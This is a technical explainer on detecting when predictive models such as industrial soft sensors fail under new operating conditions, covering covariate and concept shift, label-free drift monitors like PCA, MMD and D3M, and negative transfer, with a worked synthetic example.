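# Detecting when a predictive model no longer holds under new operating conditions, and choosing what to transfer from little data

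## What makes a predictor invalid in a new operating condition?

A predictive model turns measured inputs into an estimate of some output, using a relation that its builders fitted to past data. In industry the output is often slow or costly to measure (a chemical composition that has to go to the laboratory, say), while instruments record the inputs, such as temperatures, pressures and flows, all the time. A model of this kind is a soft sensor, and a true value of the output, when one arrives, is a label. The training data come from the plant as it ran over some period, with a particular load, feedstock and season. That is the reference condition, and the model from that period is the reference predictor. Plants move on to new conditions, and operators keep using the predictor. The survey *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) lists product demand and raw-material prices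 among the causes, and warns that a soft sensor from one condition may do badly in another. (Machine learning papers usually write "source domain" and "target domain" for the reference and the new condition.)

One example is a thickener, a large tank in which solids settle out of mine waste. Its operators want to know the concentration of the slurry leaving the bottom, because the filter presses downstream and the safety of the waste store depend on it. In *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation*, Zong, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested seven kinds of model as soft sensors in a test environment derived from a 50-metre thickener in Nanjing. Each model estimated the concentration from the feed flow, two pressures and two phase indicators. The training data covered only normal operation, with small fluctuations in the feed.

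Under a sustained high or low load from upstream, the mean absolute error of support vector regression, a standard method for fitting smooth curves, rose about sixtyfold, while that of XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, rose by about a quarter. The choice of model mattered much less for changes that barely showed in the five inputs, such as different slurry properties or a failure to dose the chemical that makes particles clump correctly. Under those changes, the errors of all seven models were within 7% of one another, and XGBoost's error was nearly 500 times its normal level.

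Zhao, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series*, used seven months of production data from a Chinese sintering plant, which bakes fine iron ore into lumps. Raw materials changed often and laboratory results came back late. Every model they compared predicted the product's chemistry less well when the production cycles were in their true order than when they were shuffled. Some of that gap probably comes from the shuffling itself, since neighbouring cycles tend to resemble each other and shuffling puts neighbours of the test cycles in the training set. The good results on shuffled data still show that the models could learn the task.

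### A limit on the expected error

No soft sensor is exactly right, so "invalid" needs a threshold. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, put it on the expected error, which statisticians call the risk. Write R(ref) for the predictor's expected error in the reference condition and R(new) for its expected error in the condition of use. The predictor has failed when

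R(new) > R(ref) + ε,

where ε is a tolerance that the user fixes in advance. The limit can also be relative, (1 + ε) times R(ref), or a plain number, such as an accuracy of 80%. Any change in the data that leaves the error under the limit is a benign shift, and an alarm about it only costs money.

Conditions can also drift from one step to the next, so someone has to choose the period over which to average the error. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) follow Podkopaev and Ramdas in averaging the expected error over all steps since deployment. This average responds slowly when the error rises after a long normal run. If a predictor runs normally for 1,000 steps and its expected error then jumps by 9 units, with a tolerance of 1, the running average crosses the limit only at the 126th bad step.

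A predictor with a low error in the reference condition may not have a low error in a new one. *Data-based Design of Inferential Sensors for Petrochemical Industry* (2021) gives an example from a fluid catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. Over 50 random splits of the data, a simple benchmark sensor with three inputs had the largest error of the seven candidates, 0.121 against 0.104 to 0.110 for the rest. Near the end of the test period, the operating conditions seem to have changed, and all the advanced sensors drifted away from the measurements while the benchmark stayed close. This is one episode of about 19 measurements, so it is weak evidence about simple sensors in general.

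### Changes in the inputs and changes in the relation

The joint distribution of inputs X and output Y can be written as P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X), where P(X) describes how often each input occurs and P(Y|X) describes how the output is distributed for given inputs. Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), whether or not P(X) also changes. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) define "concept drift" more narrowly, requiring that P(X) stay the same. They also note that tests for covariate shift assume P(Y|X) is unchanged, which usually can't be verified in practice without a separate test.

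Whether a change is covariate shift or concept shift depends on what the plant measures. When the properties of a slurry change, the physics of settling stays the same, so if those properties were among the model's inputs, this would be covariate shift. The thickener's soft sensors had no such input, so the same five readings now went with a different concentration, which is concept shift. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) likewise lists changes in the distribution of unrecorded factors among the causes of a changed P(Y|X).

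The support of a condition is the region of inputs in which it produces data. A representation is the set of internal features that a model computes from its inputs before it predicts. Both kinds of shift can occur in a representation as well as in the raw inputs. A feature, raw or computed, is consistent if its relation to the output is the same in both conditions.

### One predictor in three new conditions

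An artificial example keeps these ideas apart, because its true relation is there to inspect. In the reference condition

y = 3 min(x1, 3) + 2 x2 + noise,

where x1 and x2 are independent standard normal variables and the noise has variance 0.25. The effect of x1 grows in a straight line up to 3 and then stops, as a valve or a reaction might saturate. The reference predictor is 3 x1 + 2 x2. It lacks the cap, but x1 exceeds 3 only about once in 740 samples, and the omission adds about 0.002 to the mean squared error. The total is about 0.25, which is just the noise.

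| Condition | Inputs | True relation | Mean squared error of the reference predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | x1 and x2 standard normal | as above | about 0.25 |
| A | x1 has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 | unchanged | about 0.25 |
| B | unchanged | coefficient of x2 becomes −1 | about 9.25 |
| C | x1 near 5 | unchanged | about 36 |

Condition A is a benign covariate shift. A test with enough data would easily detect the change in x1, but the predictor would not need repair. Podkopaev and Ramdas give a similar example for a classifier. The points are at first spread evenly over a square, then become concentrated towards one corner, and a model that has learned the boundary between the classes still works.

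Condition B is pure concept shift. The predictor multiplies x2 by 2 where it should multiply by −1, so it is wrong by 3 x2, which adds 9 to the squared error. It is only slightly better than always guessing zero, which would have an error of about 10.25. The distribution of the inputs has not changed, so a monitor without labels cannot detect the shift.

In condition C, the predictor's first term gives 15, but the true contribution is 9. The gap of 6 adds 36 to the squared error, on top of the usual 0.25 from noise. This is covariate shift by definition, and the mechanism is unchanged. The predictor still fails because it uses a straight line fitted to reference data that contained almost no information about what happens beyond x1 = 3. In the reference condition, values of x1 above 4.5 occur about three times in a million. Reweighting the reference samples to resemble the new condition,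 a common remedy for covariate shift, cannot help when there are no samples in that range.

Error does not always grow this much outside the training range. *Virtual Sensing to Enable Real-Time Monitoring of Inaccessible Locations & Unmeasurable Parameters* (2024) tested a model of a heat exchanger on 50 simulations whose inlet velocity, inlet temperature and wall heat flux lay about 15% outside the training ranges. The average error grew by a factor of 1.84. It was about 1.6 times as large below the range as above it, which the paper attributes to the flow there being close to the transition from laminar flow, where its structure changes faster. How far a model can safely extrapolate depends on how soon the true relation changes outside the training range, which cannot be determined from the reference data alone.

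### Concept shift where the two conditions do not overlap

We can classify condition C as covariate shift only because we know the formula. Suppose instead that the relation in the reference condition had been 3 x1 + 2 x2 with no cap, and that it changed to the known formula when the plant moved to condition C. The data from condition C would be exactly the same, and the data from the reference condition would be nearly the same. An engineer with samples from both conditions could therefore hardly tell whether there had been no concept shift or a large one.

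Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that this is a flaw in the usual definition. Earlier theory measures concept shift as the average difference between the two relations over the inputs of one condition. Where the other condition never produces data, its P(Y|X) can take any value without contradicting anything, so the average can take any value too. (Strictly, a normal distribution has some density everywhere, so the supports in the example do overlap at x1 = 5. With any realistic number of samples the difference is academic.)

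Their repair is to compare neighbours. Optimal transport pairs the reference inputs with the new inputs so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible, and a small entropy penalty makes the pairing unique. Concept shift then becomes the average distance between the output distributions of partners, and it exists whether or not the supports overlap. It also enters a bound:

new error ≤ reference error + a × (covariate shift) + b × (paired concept shift),

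where a and b depend on how steeply the predictor and the loss can change.

However, the repaired quantity no longer indicates whether the mechanism has changed. With absolute error and a negligible penalty, the paired concept shift in the example is about 2.4 in condition B and about 9 in condition C, even though the relation in C is unchanged. Paired points in C are about 5 units apart, and their outputs differ only for that reason. The bound is close to the true absolute error in B (2.8 against 2.4) but loose in C (27 against 6).

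Cai and colleagues instead compare the two relations only where both conditions have a fair amount of data. If p and q are the two input densities, they weight each point in proportion to pq/(p + q), which is small wherever either density is small. The rise in error then splits into one part from a changed relation in this shared region and two parts from shifts in the inputs. In the example, this method attributes B's whole increase to the relation and C's whole increase to the inputs. The result for C is correct in theory, but an estimate would depend on a shared region with almost no reference samples.

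### When old knowledge does harm

Once a predictor has failed, its owner can still try to reuse parts of it. The alternative is the new-condition-only model, trained from scratch on whatever labels the new condition has supplied. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, define the negative transfer gap as

(error in the new condition with reference data) − (error in the new condition without them),

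for the same algorithm in both terms, because otherwise a difference in method could pass for an effect of the data. A positive gap is negative transfer.

The gap depends on the number of new labels as well as on the distance between the conditions. With no labels, the baseline is close to guessing, so almost any reference knowledge improves on it, but when labels are plentiful, even a slightly different reference condition can do harm. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (2020) points out that computing the baseline's error, and therefore the gap, requires labels from the new condition.

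In the example, even a crude method can outperform the reference predictor. Suppose an operator in condition C obtains one label and uses that value as the estimate for every later sample. The expected squared error is 8.5, against 36 for the reference predictor. This comparison is looser than Wang and colleagues allow, since the methods differ. In condition B the same method gives an error of about 20.5, so the damaged predictor, at 9.25, is still the better choice. With five labels, the operator could do something less crude, such as refitting a coefficient.

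An increase in error alone does not show which coefficient to refit or which term to keep. In condition B, the term 3 x1 is sound and the term 2 x2 causes the added error; dropping x2 reduces the error from 9.25 to 1.25. In condition C, the term 2 x2 is exactly right, and replacing 3 x1 with the constant 9 brings the error back to 0.25. By the formula, x1 is a consistent feature in C, but its fitted coefficient is useless there.

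The cause matters in the same way outside arithmetic. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. If it starts to err because the airport is new, its engineers should collect more images and retrain the model, but if the camera has degraded, they should replace it. So the people responsible for a predictor must decide, usually with few labels, whether to stop trusting it and which of its features and parameters to carry over into the new condition.

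## What can a monitor learn from the new inputs alone?

Because labels arrive late or never, many monitors use only the inputs. They compare new inputs with stored ones from the reference condition and raise an alarm when the difference is larger than expected by chance.

### Scoring one sample at a time

Process engineers often use principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the reference inputs vary most. An engineer centres and scales the inputs, keeps the k directions with the largest variance and writes them as the columns of a matrix P. A new input x has the coordinates t = Pᵀx along those directions, and the monitor computes two numbers from it:

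T² = t1²/λ1 + … + tk²/λk

SPE = ‖x − Pt‖²

where λi is the variance of the reference data along direction i. The first number is Hotelling's T-squared, the distance from the reference mean measured in units of the usual spread. The second is the squared prediction error, also called Q. It measures how badly the k directions reconstruct x, and it has nothing to do with the prediction of y.

Two pressure gauges on the same pipe show why a plant needs both T² and the squared prediction error. Suppose each reading has a standard deviation of 1, but the two normally differ by only about 0.1. If one gauge reads 1 and the other −1, both values are ordinary and T² along the main direction is zero. But the squared prediction error is 2, about 400 times its normal average, because the readings differ by far more than usual.

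An alarm also needs a control limit. Daemi, Gopaluni and Huang, in *Process Monitoring using Domain-Adversarial Probabilistic Principal Component Analysis*, describe the usual aim of keeping almost all data from normal operation inside the limits. For normally distributed inputs with known variances, T² follows a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. If the engineer estimates the variances from n samples, the limit becomes k(n² − 1)/(n(n − k)) times a percentile of the F distribution with k and n − k degrees of freedom. The squared prediction error is commonly approximated as g times a chi-squared variable with h degrees of freedom, where g = v/(2m), h = 2m²/v, and m and v are the mean and variance of the error in reference data. With plenty of data, the engineer can simply set the limit for each statistic at its 99th percentile in held-out reference samples.

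Daemi and colleagues use a probabilistic version, in which a few hidden variables plus noise generate the inputs, and compute T² from the estimated hidden variables. They note that a model built in one operating mode does not detect faults well in another, because the data distribution differs.

In the artificial example both inputs have variance 1, so T² is x1² + x2², and its 99% limit is 9.21. (With both directions kept, the squared prediction error is always zero.) An input at x1 = 5, x2 = 0 scores 25, and the monitor flags it, which is the right result in condition C. But T² treats all directions alike, and the cap in the true relation affects only one of them. An input at x1 = −5 or x2 = 5 would also score 25, even though the reference predictor is exactly right there.

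This monitor barely detects condition A. The mean of x1 has moved to 1 but its spread has halved, so only about 0.6% of single samples exceed the limit, compared with 1% in the reference condition.

An autoencoder extends the squared prediction error to curved relations between inputs. It is a neural network that compresses x to a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it as x̂. Its score is the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖². *Addressing Concept Drift in Machine Learning-Based Monitoring of Manufacturing Processes* (Jourdan, 2024) describes monitoring with an autoencoder by training it on reference data, storing its errors on those data, and watching for a significant change in the errors on new data. A large error means that the input breaks a pattern of the reference inputs, but the reference predictor may not depend on that pattern.

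### Comparing a whole window with the reference

A monitor can detect small changes by pooling samples. Over 25 independent reference samples, the mean of x1 has a standard error of 1/√25 = 0.2. Condition A moves that mean by 1, or five standard errors, so almost every window of 25 samples raises an alarm, although the predictor's error has not grown. With a large enough window, even a tiny benign shift would raise alarms this often.

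Comparing means misses changes in a distribution's shape. Two-sample tests check more generally whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one input at a time, using the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. With K inputs there are K tests, and under the Bonferroni correction the monitor declares a change only if at least one test is significant at level α/K. These tests can miss a change that appears only in combinations of inputs, as with the two gauges.

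Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all inputs jointly. It starts from a similarity between two samples, k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical samples and near 0 for distant ones. Then

MMD² = (average similarity among reference samples) + (average similarity among new samples) − 2 × (average similarity between reference and new samples).

If the distributions are equal, the terms cancel, apart from noise. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) sets σ to the median distance between points and uses a permutation test to find the significance. The test pools the samples, splits them at random many times and counts how often the value is at least as large as for the original split.

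A further method is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. Rabanser and colleagues train it on half of each set and test it on the other half. If its accuracy is significantly above 50%, the inputs have changed. Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, give the limit on what any such classifier can achieve:

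lowest possible error = ½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is half the integral of |p − q| for the two input densities p and q. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. In condition A, TV is about 0.55, so the best classifier is right 77% of the time. In condition B it is right 50% of the time, like a coin. Anyone who read this accuracy as a measure of danger would rank the harmless condition above the harmful one.

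The monitor can also run these tests on the predictor's own representation or outputs. Rabanser and colleagues compared many combinations of representation and test on two datasets of small images, and testing the outputs of the classifier already in use worked best overall. Such a test isn't affected by input changes that leave the outputs the same, which should reduce needless alarms. However, many different inputs can produce the same output. In the example, x1 = 5 and x2 = −7.5 give a prediction of 0, the most typical value, while the true output is −6. A monitor of the outputs would pass this sample, but T² would flag it.

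### Why condition B stays invisible

The failure to detect condition B does not depend on which of these methods the operator picks. Let D stand for everything fixed beforehand: the reference data with their labels, the predictor and any trained autoencoder. Let X1, …, Xn be the new inputs, and let U be the random numbers that the monitor draws, for instance to split samples in a permutation test. Any statistic without new labels has the form

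S = g(D, X1, …, Xn, U).

Suppose that the samples are independent and that P(X) is unchanged. Then X1, …, Xn have the same joint distribution before and after the change in P(Y|X), and U does not depend on the change either. So S has the same distribution before and after, and the probability that S exceeds its limit is the same. The chance of detecting the failure equals the false-alarm rate. (For samples correlated in time, the distribution of the whole sequence must be unchanged.)

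The proof holds for any function g, so it also covers the predictor's confidence, its internal features, the disagreement between several models, and feature attributions, which are the shares of each prediction that an explanation method assigns to each input. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) uses these attributions for monitoring. Collecting more input data does not help. In condition B, T² flags 1% of the samples however long the plant runs, while the squared error is 37 times its normal value.

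In a real plant, whatever changes the relation between inputs and output may also shift a measured input, which a monitor could detect. Jourdan notes that methods based on input data assume that most changes do this. The thickener in Nanjing is a counterexample, since changes in the slurry's properties barely showed in the five inputs.

### Inputs that have changed do not determine the error

A monitor that detects a change in the inputs cannot work out the model's new error from them without further assumptions. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, and the result holds even when the full reference distribution and the new P(X) are known exactly. The accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be identified only if these distributions, together with the assumptions, leave a single possible P(Y|X) in the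 new condition. Estimating the accuracy is therefore in general as hard as finding the best predictor.

Their illustration mixes two bell curves, which could describe a sensor reading with mean 0 for good parts and mean 2 for defective ones, and standard deviation 1 for both. In the reference condition, half of the parts are defective, and a classifier that rejects parts reading above 2 is wrong 26% of the time. Later, the readings look like a mixture of 90% from the lower curve and 10% from the upper one. One explanation is label shift, in which only 10% of parts are now defective but good and defective parts each read as before. The error is then 7%. Another is covariate shift, in which each reading still carries the same probability of a defect as in the reference condition. The error is then 22%. The distribution of unlabelled readings is identical in both cases, so a monitor of the readings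 cannot distinguish the two explanations, though an engineer who knows how defects arise can.

If the input distribution has changed but the relationship between inputs and outputs has not (covariate shift), and the new support lies inside the reference support, reweighting the reference errors by the ratio of new to reference input density gives the new error. This method would correctly show that the model still holds in condition A, but for condition C there are almost no reference samples to reweight. Methods that estimate error from confidence or from disagreement between models need their own assumptions.

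The same obstacle limits attempts to repair the predictor without new labels. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) considers a learner that must produce a classifier for the new condition from labelled reference samples and unlabelled new samples. The paper examines three assumptions: covariate shift, similar input distributions, and the existence of a single classifier in the class considered that has low error in both conditions.

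One of their constructions puts the reference inputs on the odd points of a fine grid, all with label 0, and the new inputs on the even points. Measured over intervals, the two distributions are almost equal. No input occurs in both conditions, so covariate shift holds whatever the labels on the even points are, including all 0 or all 1. The learner receives the same data in these two cases, and its classifier's error rates on the new inputs add up to 1, so in one case it is wrong at least half the time. Covariate shift and similar inputs therefore don't guarantee a low error rate on the new inputs. A related construction shows that covariate shift and the existence of a classifier that does well in both conditions don't guarantee it either.

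According to an earlier result that the paper cites, similar inputs are enough if a single classifier also works well under both the old and new conditions. But checking that such a classifier exists requires labels from the new condition.

Ben-David and colleagues also show that reweighting can increase error. In their example, the reference inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere, and the new inputs lie between 0.9 and 1. The classifier can only choose a threshold, predicting 1 below it and 0 above. Trained on all the reference data without reweighting, it puts the threshold at 0.7 and predicts 0 for every new input. Reweighting towards the new inputs makes it predict 1 for them. If the relation between inputs and labels is unchanged, reweighting cuts the error from 100% to almost nothing. If the labels in the new condition have flipped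 to 0, reweighting raises the error from almost nothing to 100%, even though the inputs are the same.

### Why healthy plants set off alarms

The window tests above assume independent samples, but production samples are rarely independent. Temperatures drift over hours and tools wear over days, so neighbouring samples resemble one another. Suppose x1 in the example keeps its mean of 0 and variance of 1, but successive values have a correlation of 0.9. The mean of 25 samples then has a standard deviation of 0.70, but the test assumes 0.2. A test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 1% would flag about 46% of the windows even though nothing is wrong.

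Jourdan adds a second cause. A recent window covers only part of normal operation, such as a single state of wear, while the reference set covers the full range. Engineers may also have staged faults to collect enough examples, so the reference set contains far more worn tools or bad parts than a normal week does.

Jourdan trained seven models to recognise worn tools on a small computer-controlled milling machine, then altered the process in four ways. The monitors compared 48 features of the vibration signal with reference data, using windows of 50 samples kept in their original order. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that were correct with the share of changed windows that raised an alarm. A monitor that flags every window scores 0.667 here.

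| Change to the process | Mean accuracy of the seven models (98.5% before) | F1 of plain MMD | F1 of MMD with a local reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New spindle motor | 83.4% | 0.668 | 0.923 |
| Plate mounted slightly crooked | 95.8% | 0.668 | 0.050 |
| Cutters with three flutes | 55.1% | 0.668 | 0.922 |
| Feed rates raised by 10% | 53.7% | 0.668 | 0.920 |

Plain MMD and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests flagged almost every window, changed or not. Jourdan's remedy is a local reference: for each new sample, the monitor finds the nearest reference sample in the class the model predicted, and MMD compares the window only with those neighbours. A window full of worn tools is therefore compared with worn tools. This version detected the three changes that did serious harm and rarely flagged the crooked plate, which did little harm.

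The improvement is large, but it was measured on one machine, and Jourdan chose the number of neighbours within the same case study. The alarm also doesn't show how much accuracy the models lost. Their accuracy fell by 15 percentage points with the new motor and by 45 with the faster feed, yet the monitor's scores for the two are practically equal.

The results of monitoring a model's confidence depended heavily on the model. With a random forest, which averages many decision trees, a plain Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on prediction uncertainty scored between 0.92 and 0.94 on the three harmful changes at the strictest significance level. With a single decision tree, the test scored zero, perhaps because such a tree tends to assign full confidence to all its predictions.

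Another option is to model the time dependence. *Continual learning-based probabilistic slow feature analysis for monitoring multimode nonstationary processes* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes the inputs through slowly changing hidden variables, each equal to a fraction of its previous value plus fresh noise. In the example above, the differences x1(t) − 0.9 x1(t − 1) are independent even though the readings are not, so a test on those differences has the right false-alarm rate. The method still needs a small set of data from each new operating mode, and someone has to recognise that the mode is new and not a fault.

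A monitor that tests often enough will raise false alarms even when the samples are independent. A daily test at the 5% level has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. *Detection of data drift and outliers affecting machine learning model performance* (2020) reports that ordinary tests repeated on each new batch have unacceptably high false-alarm rates, unlike tests designed for repeated use.

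Some statistics are useless on small batches. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data that did not change. One statistic it tested was the population stability index, which is common in credit scoring and compares the share of samples in each of ten bins. The index raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50, on 12 days with batches of 150 and on fewer than 2 with batches of 200. These false alarms come mostly from sampling noise, which with 50 samples and ten bins gives an average index of about 0.18 per feature. The usual alarm threshold is 0.2, and there were 14 features. MMD rarely raised a false alarm, but it also missed nearly all of the changes that Singh introduced into one feature. Singh drew the batches independently, so the simulation leaves out the correlation that caused problems in milling.

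Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Reliability of Failure Prediction Models through Concept Drift Monitoring*, tested such alarms on random forests that predict disk failures at the storage company Backblaze and job failures at Google and Alibaba. The share of features that changed from one period to the next did not indicate whether the model had lost accuracy. They then retrained each model only when a Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor on all features raised an alarm. On the Backblaze data the monitor raised an alarm in every period, so it saved nothing over routine retraining. On the Alibaba data it never raised one, so the model was never updated and its area under the ROC curve was 0.58, against 0.62 with routine retraining (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). In a separate check on the Alibaba data, the same monitor had flagged about two thirds of the periods in which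 accuracy fell, so its good results there did not carry over to deciding when to retrain.

Testing only the features that mattered most to the model helped on both the Backblaze and Alibaba datasets. For Backblaze, the operator would have needed 72% of the labels for a score of 0.95, compared with 0.96 with routine retraining. For Alibaba, 35% of the labels gave a score of 0.61. On the Google data, this approach scored 0.81, compared with 0.83 when all features were tested. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues advise operators to try several monitors on their own data before relying on one.

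## Can growing errors be estimated before new labels arrive?

An operator who gets an alarm about changed inputs still has to find out whether the predictor's error has grown. Some monitors estimate that error directly. Because the inputs alone do not determine the error, these monitors rely on an assumption in place of the missing labels, and their estimates are unreliable when that assumption is false.

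### Confidence and disagreement

A classifier usually supplies a confidence with each prediction, such as the probability it assigns to the class it picks. Garg and colleagues, who proved the impossibility result described above, also proposed a practical estimate called Average Thresholded Confidence. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of labelled reference samples. The method sets a threshold that 90% of the reference confidences exceed, then estimates accuracy in the new condition as the share of unlabelled samples whose confidence is above that threshold. On standard benchmarks, mostly of images, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

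The method assumes that the match between confidence and accuracy still holds in the new condition. In the earlier example of good and defective parts, the same readings were consistent with two very different error rates, but a confidence threshold gives the same estimate for both. Confidence can also rise while accuracy falls. For example, logistic regression becomes more confident the further an input lies from its decision boundary, even far outside the reference support.

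Another option is to compare several models. If two classifiers do equally well in the reference condition but give different answers for a new input, at least one of them is wrong. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan used this idea to build the Detectron test in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022). It trains extra classifiers to agree with the deployed one on reference data and disagree with it on the new inputs. If they disagree more often than they do on held-out reference inputs, the test raises an alarm, sometimes with as few as ten new samples. The test assumes covariate shift. It also needs the training data and a round of training for every new batch, which is awkward for a monitor that runs on a small device or isn't allowed to store patient records.

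### D3M

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, remove that burden with Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M). The classifier is a neural network with a Bayesian last layer. This layer computes the mean and variance of a normal distribution for each class's score, where an ordinary last layer computes a single score. Training rewards a high probability for the correct label and penalises score distributions far from a standard normal one. The base prediction ȳ is the class with the highest probability after averaging over the score distributions.

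For a batch of m unlabelled inputs, the monitor draws scores for each input, turns them into probabilities and draws a class ŷ at random from those probabilities. It repeats this K times (5,000 in the experiments) and computes

d(k) = (number of inputs with ŷ ≠ ȳ on draw k) / m

φ = the largest of d(1), …, d(K).

Before deployment, the monitor computes φ for 1,000 batches of m held-out reference inputs and stores the values. After deployment, it computes φ for each new batch and raises an alarm if the result reaches the 1 − α quantile of the stored values, where α is the false-alarm rate the operator accepts. This step needs neither labels nor training data.

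Suppose a drawn class differs from the base prediction 5% of the time on reference inputs. For batches of ten, the largest of 5,000 disagreement rates is then nearly always 40% or 50%. If the network becomes less certain, so that a drawn class differs 20% of the time, the largest rate is nearly always 70% or 80%. Small batches make the threshold coarse, because with ten inputs the rates move in steps of ten percentage points. With α = 10%, the threshold in this example is 50%, and about 27% of healthy batches reach it.

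The implementation draws the scores for each input separately, so the classes on draw k do not come from a single alternative classifier. φ therefore depends only on how uncertain the network is about each input in the batch. This makes D3M similar to a confidence monitor, and it can miss inputs on which the network is confidently wrong.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three public datasets where the new condition was known to reduce accuracy. For heart disease, they trained on patients from Cleveland and Hungary and tested on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. CIFAR-10.1 is a set of small photographs collected to resemble the older CIFAR-10 set. Camelyon17 contains images of lymph node tissue, and the new images came from a hospital not in the training data. The table gives the share of batches that raised an alarm, with α at 10%.

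| Data | Monitor | 10 inputs | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | D3M | 38% | 25% | 69% | 93% | 99% |
| | Detectron | 24% | 57% | 82% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10.1 | D3M | 40% | 45% | 74% | 91% | 99% |
| | Detectron | 37% | 54% | 83% | – | – |
| Camelyon17 | D3M | 89% | 93% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| | Detectron | 97% | 100% | 96% | – | – |

D3M performs about as well as the Detectron and takes less computation to run, but its results vary a lot. On batches of 50 inputs from the heart data, the standard deviation over ten training runs was 33 percentage points. A classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones detected 98% of those batches, but only 4% of the batches from CIFAR-10.1, where the images look much like the old ones.

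These detection rates are probably optimistic because Nguyen and colleagues chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected the deterioration, and an operator does not have data from a failure that has not happened yet. They also counted only runs whose false-alarm rate on fresh reference data was below 10%, and kept training until they had ten such runs, but an operator can make the same check before deployment.

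The test on hospital records, which cover more than 200,000 patients in seven hospitals, included a benign shift. The classifier predicted death within 14 days. When trained on records up to 2017, it lost little or no accuracy in the half-years from 2018 to 2021. D3M kept its false-alarm rate low at α = 5%, while the competing monitors raised more alarms. In another test, a model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 was tested on data with a growing share of patients over 85, and its performance clearly fell. All the monitors detected this, which is unsurprising because the death rate was 0.8% in the younger group and 7.8% in the older one.

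### What the guarantee behind D3M covers

The theory concerns an idealised D3M that searches through every model with a low enough error in the reference condition. A shift is deteriorating if one of these models disagrees with the base classifier more often on new inputs than on reference inputs. If a shift is not deteriorating, the false-alarm rate is at most α plus a term that shrinks exponentially with the number of training samples. Given enough inputs, the test detects a deteriorating shift with high probability if the largest possible disagreement is greater in the new condition than in the reference condition. Otherwise, the detection rate stays at around α however many inputs arrive. This can happen when the base classifier is poorly trained, because the search then includes models that already disagree with it a lot in the reference condition.

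Disagreement of this kind is not the same as error. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the true labels follow the same rule in both conditions, which excludes concept shift. If that rule is among the models searched, any rise in error implies disagreement, because the true rule disagrees with the classifier more often. To infer a rise in error from disagreement, they require the disagreement rate to grow by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the two input distributions and ε is the error in the reference condition. No actual shift can meet this requirement, because two fixed classifiers disagree on a fixed set of inputs. The probability of any set can change by at most the total variation distance, so the disagreement rate can grow by at most κ.

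The guarantee therefore covers alarms about inputs on which equally good models could disagree, and some of those alarms will be false. The artificial example shows the difference between disagreement and error, although it predicts a number rather than a class. In condition C, a straight line and the capped formula have nearly the same error in the reference condition but differ by 6 at x1 = 5. An ideal disagreement monitor correctly raises an alarm, but it would raise the same alarm if the true relation had no cap and the predictor were exactly right. In condition A, the good models agree and the monitor raises no alarm, which is an improvement on the input tests. It also raises no alarm in condition B, although the predictor has failed.

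### Changes in feature attributions

A monitor can also compare how much each feature contributes to the predictions. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, do this with Shapley values. The Shapley value of a feature is the average change in the prediction when the feature's value becomes known, taken over all orders in which the features could become known. The values for one sample add up to the difference between its prediction and the average prediction. For a linear predictor with independent inputs, the Shapley value of feature j is

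S(j) = a(j) × (x(j) − μ(j)),

where a(j) is the coefficient and μ(j) is the feature's mean.

The monitor computes these values for held-out reference samples and for new samples, then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier's area under the ROC curve is close to 0.5, the predictor uses the new inputs much as it used the old ones. If the area is larger, the coefficients show which contributions have changed.

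Monitoring Shapley values avoids alarms about changes in features the predictor ignores, because those features have a Shapley value of zero. It can also reveal changes that separate tests of each input miss. Mougan and colleagues trained a model to predict the product of two independent inputs, then gave the inputs a correlation of 0.2. With 50,000 samples, Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the inputs detected no change (p = 0.33 and 0.60), but the same tests on the Shapley values gave p-values of practically zero.

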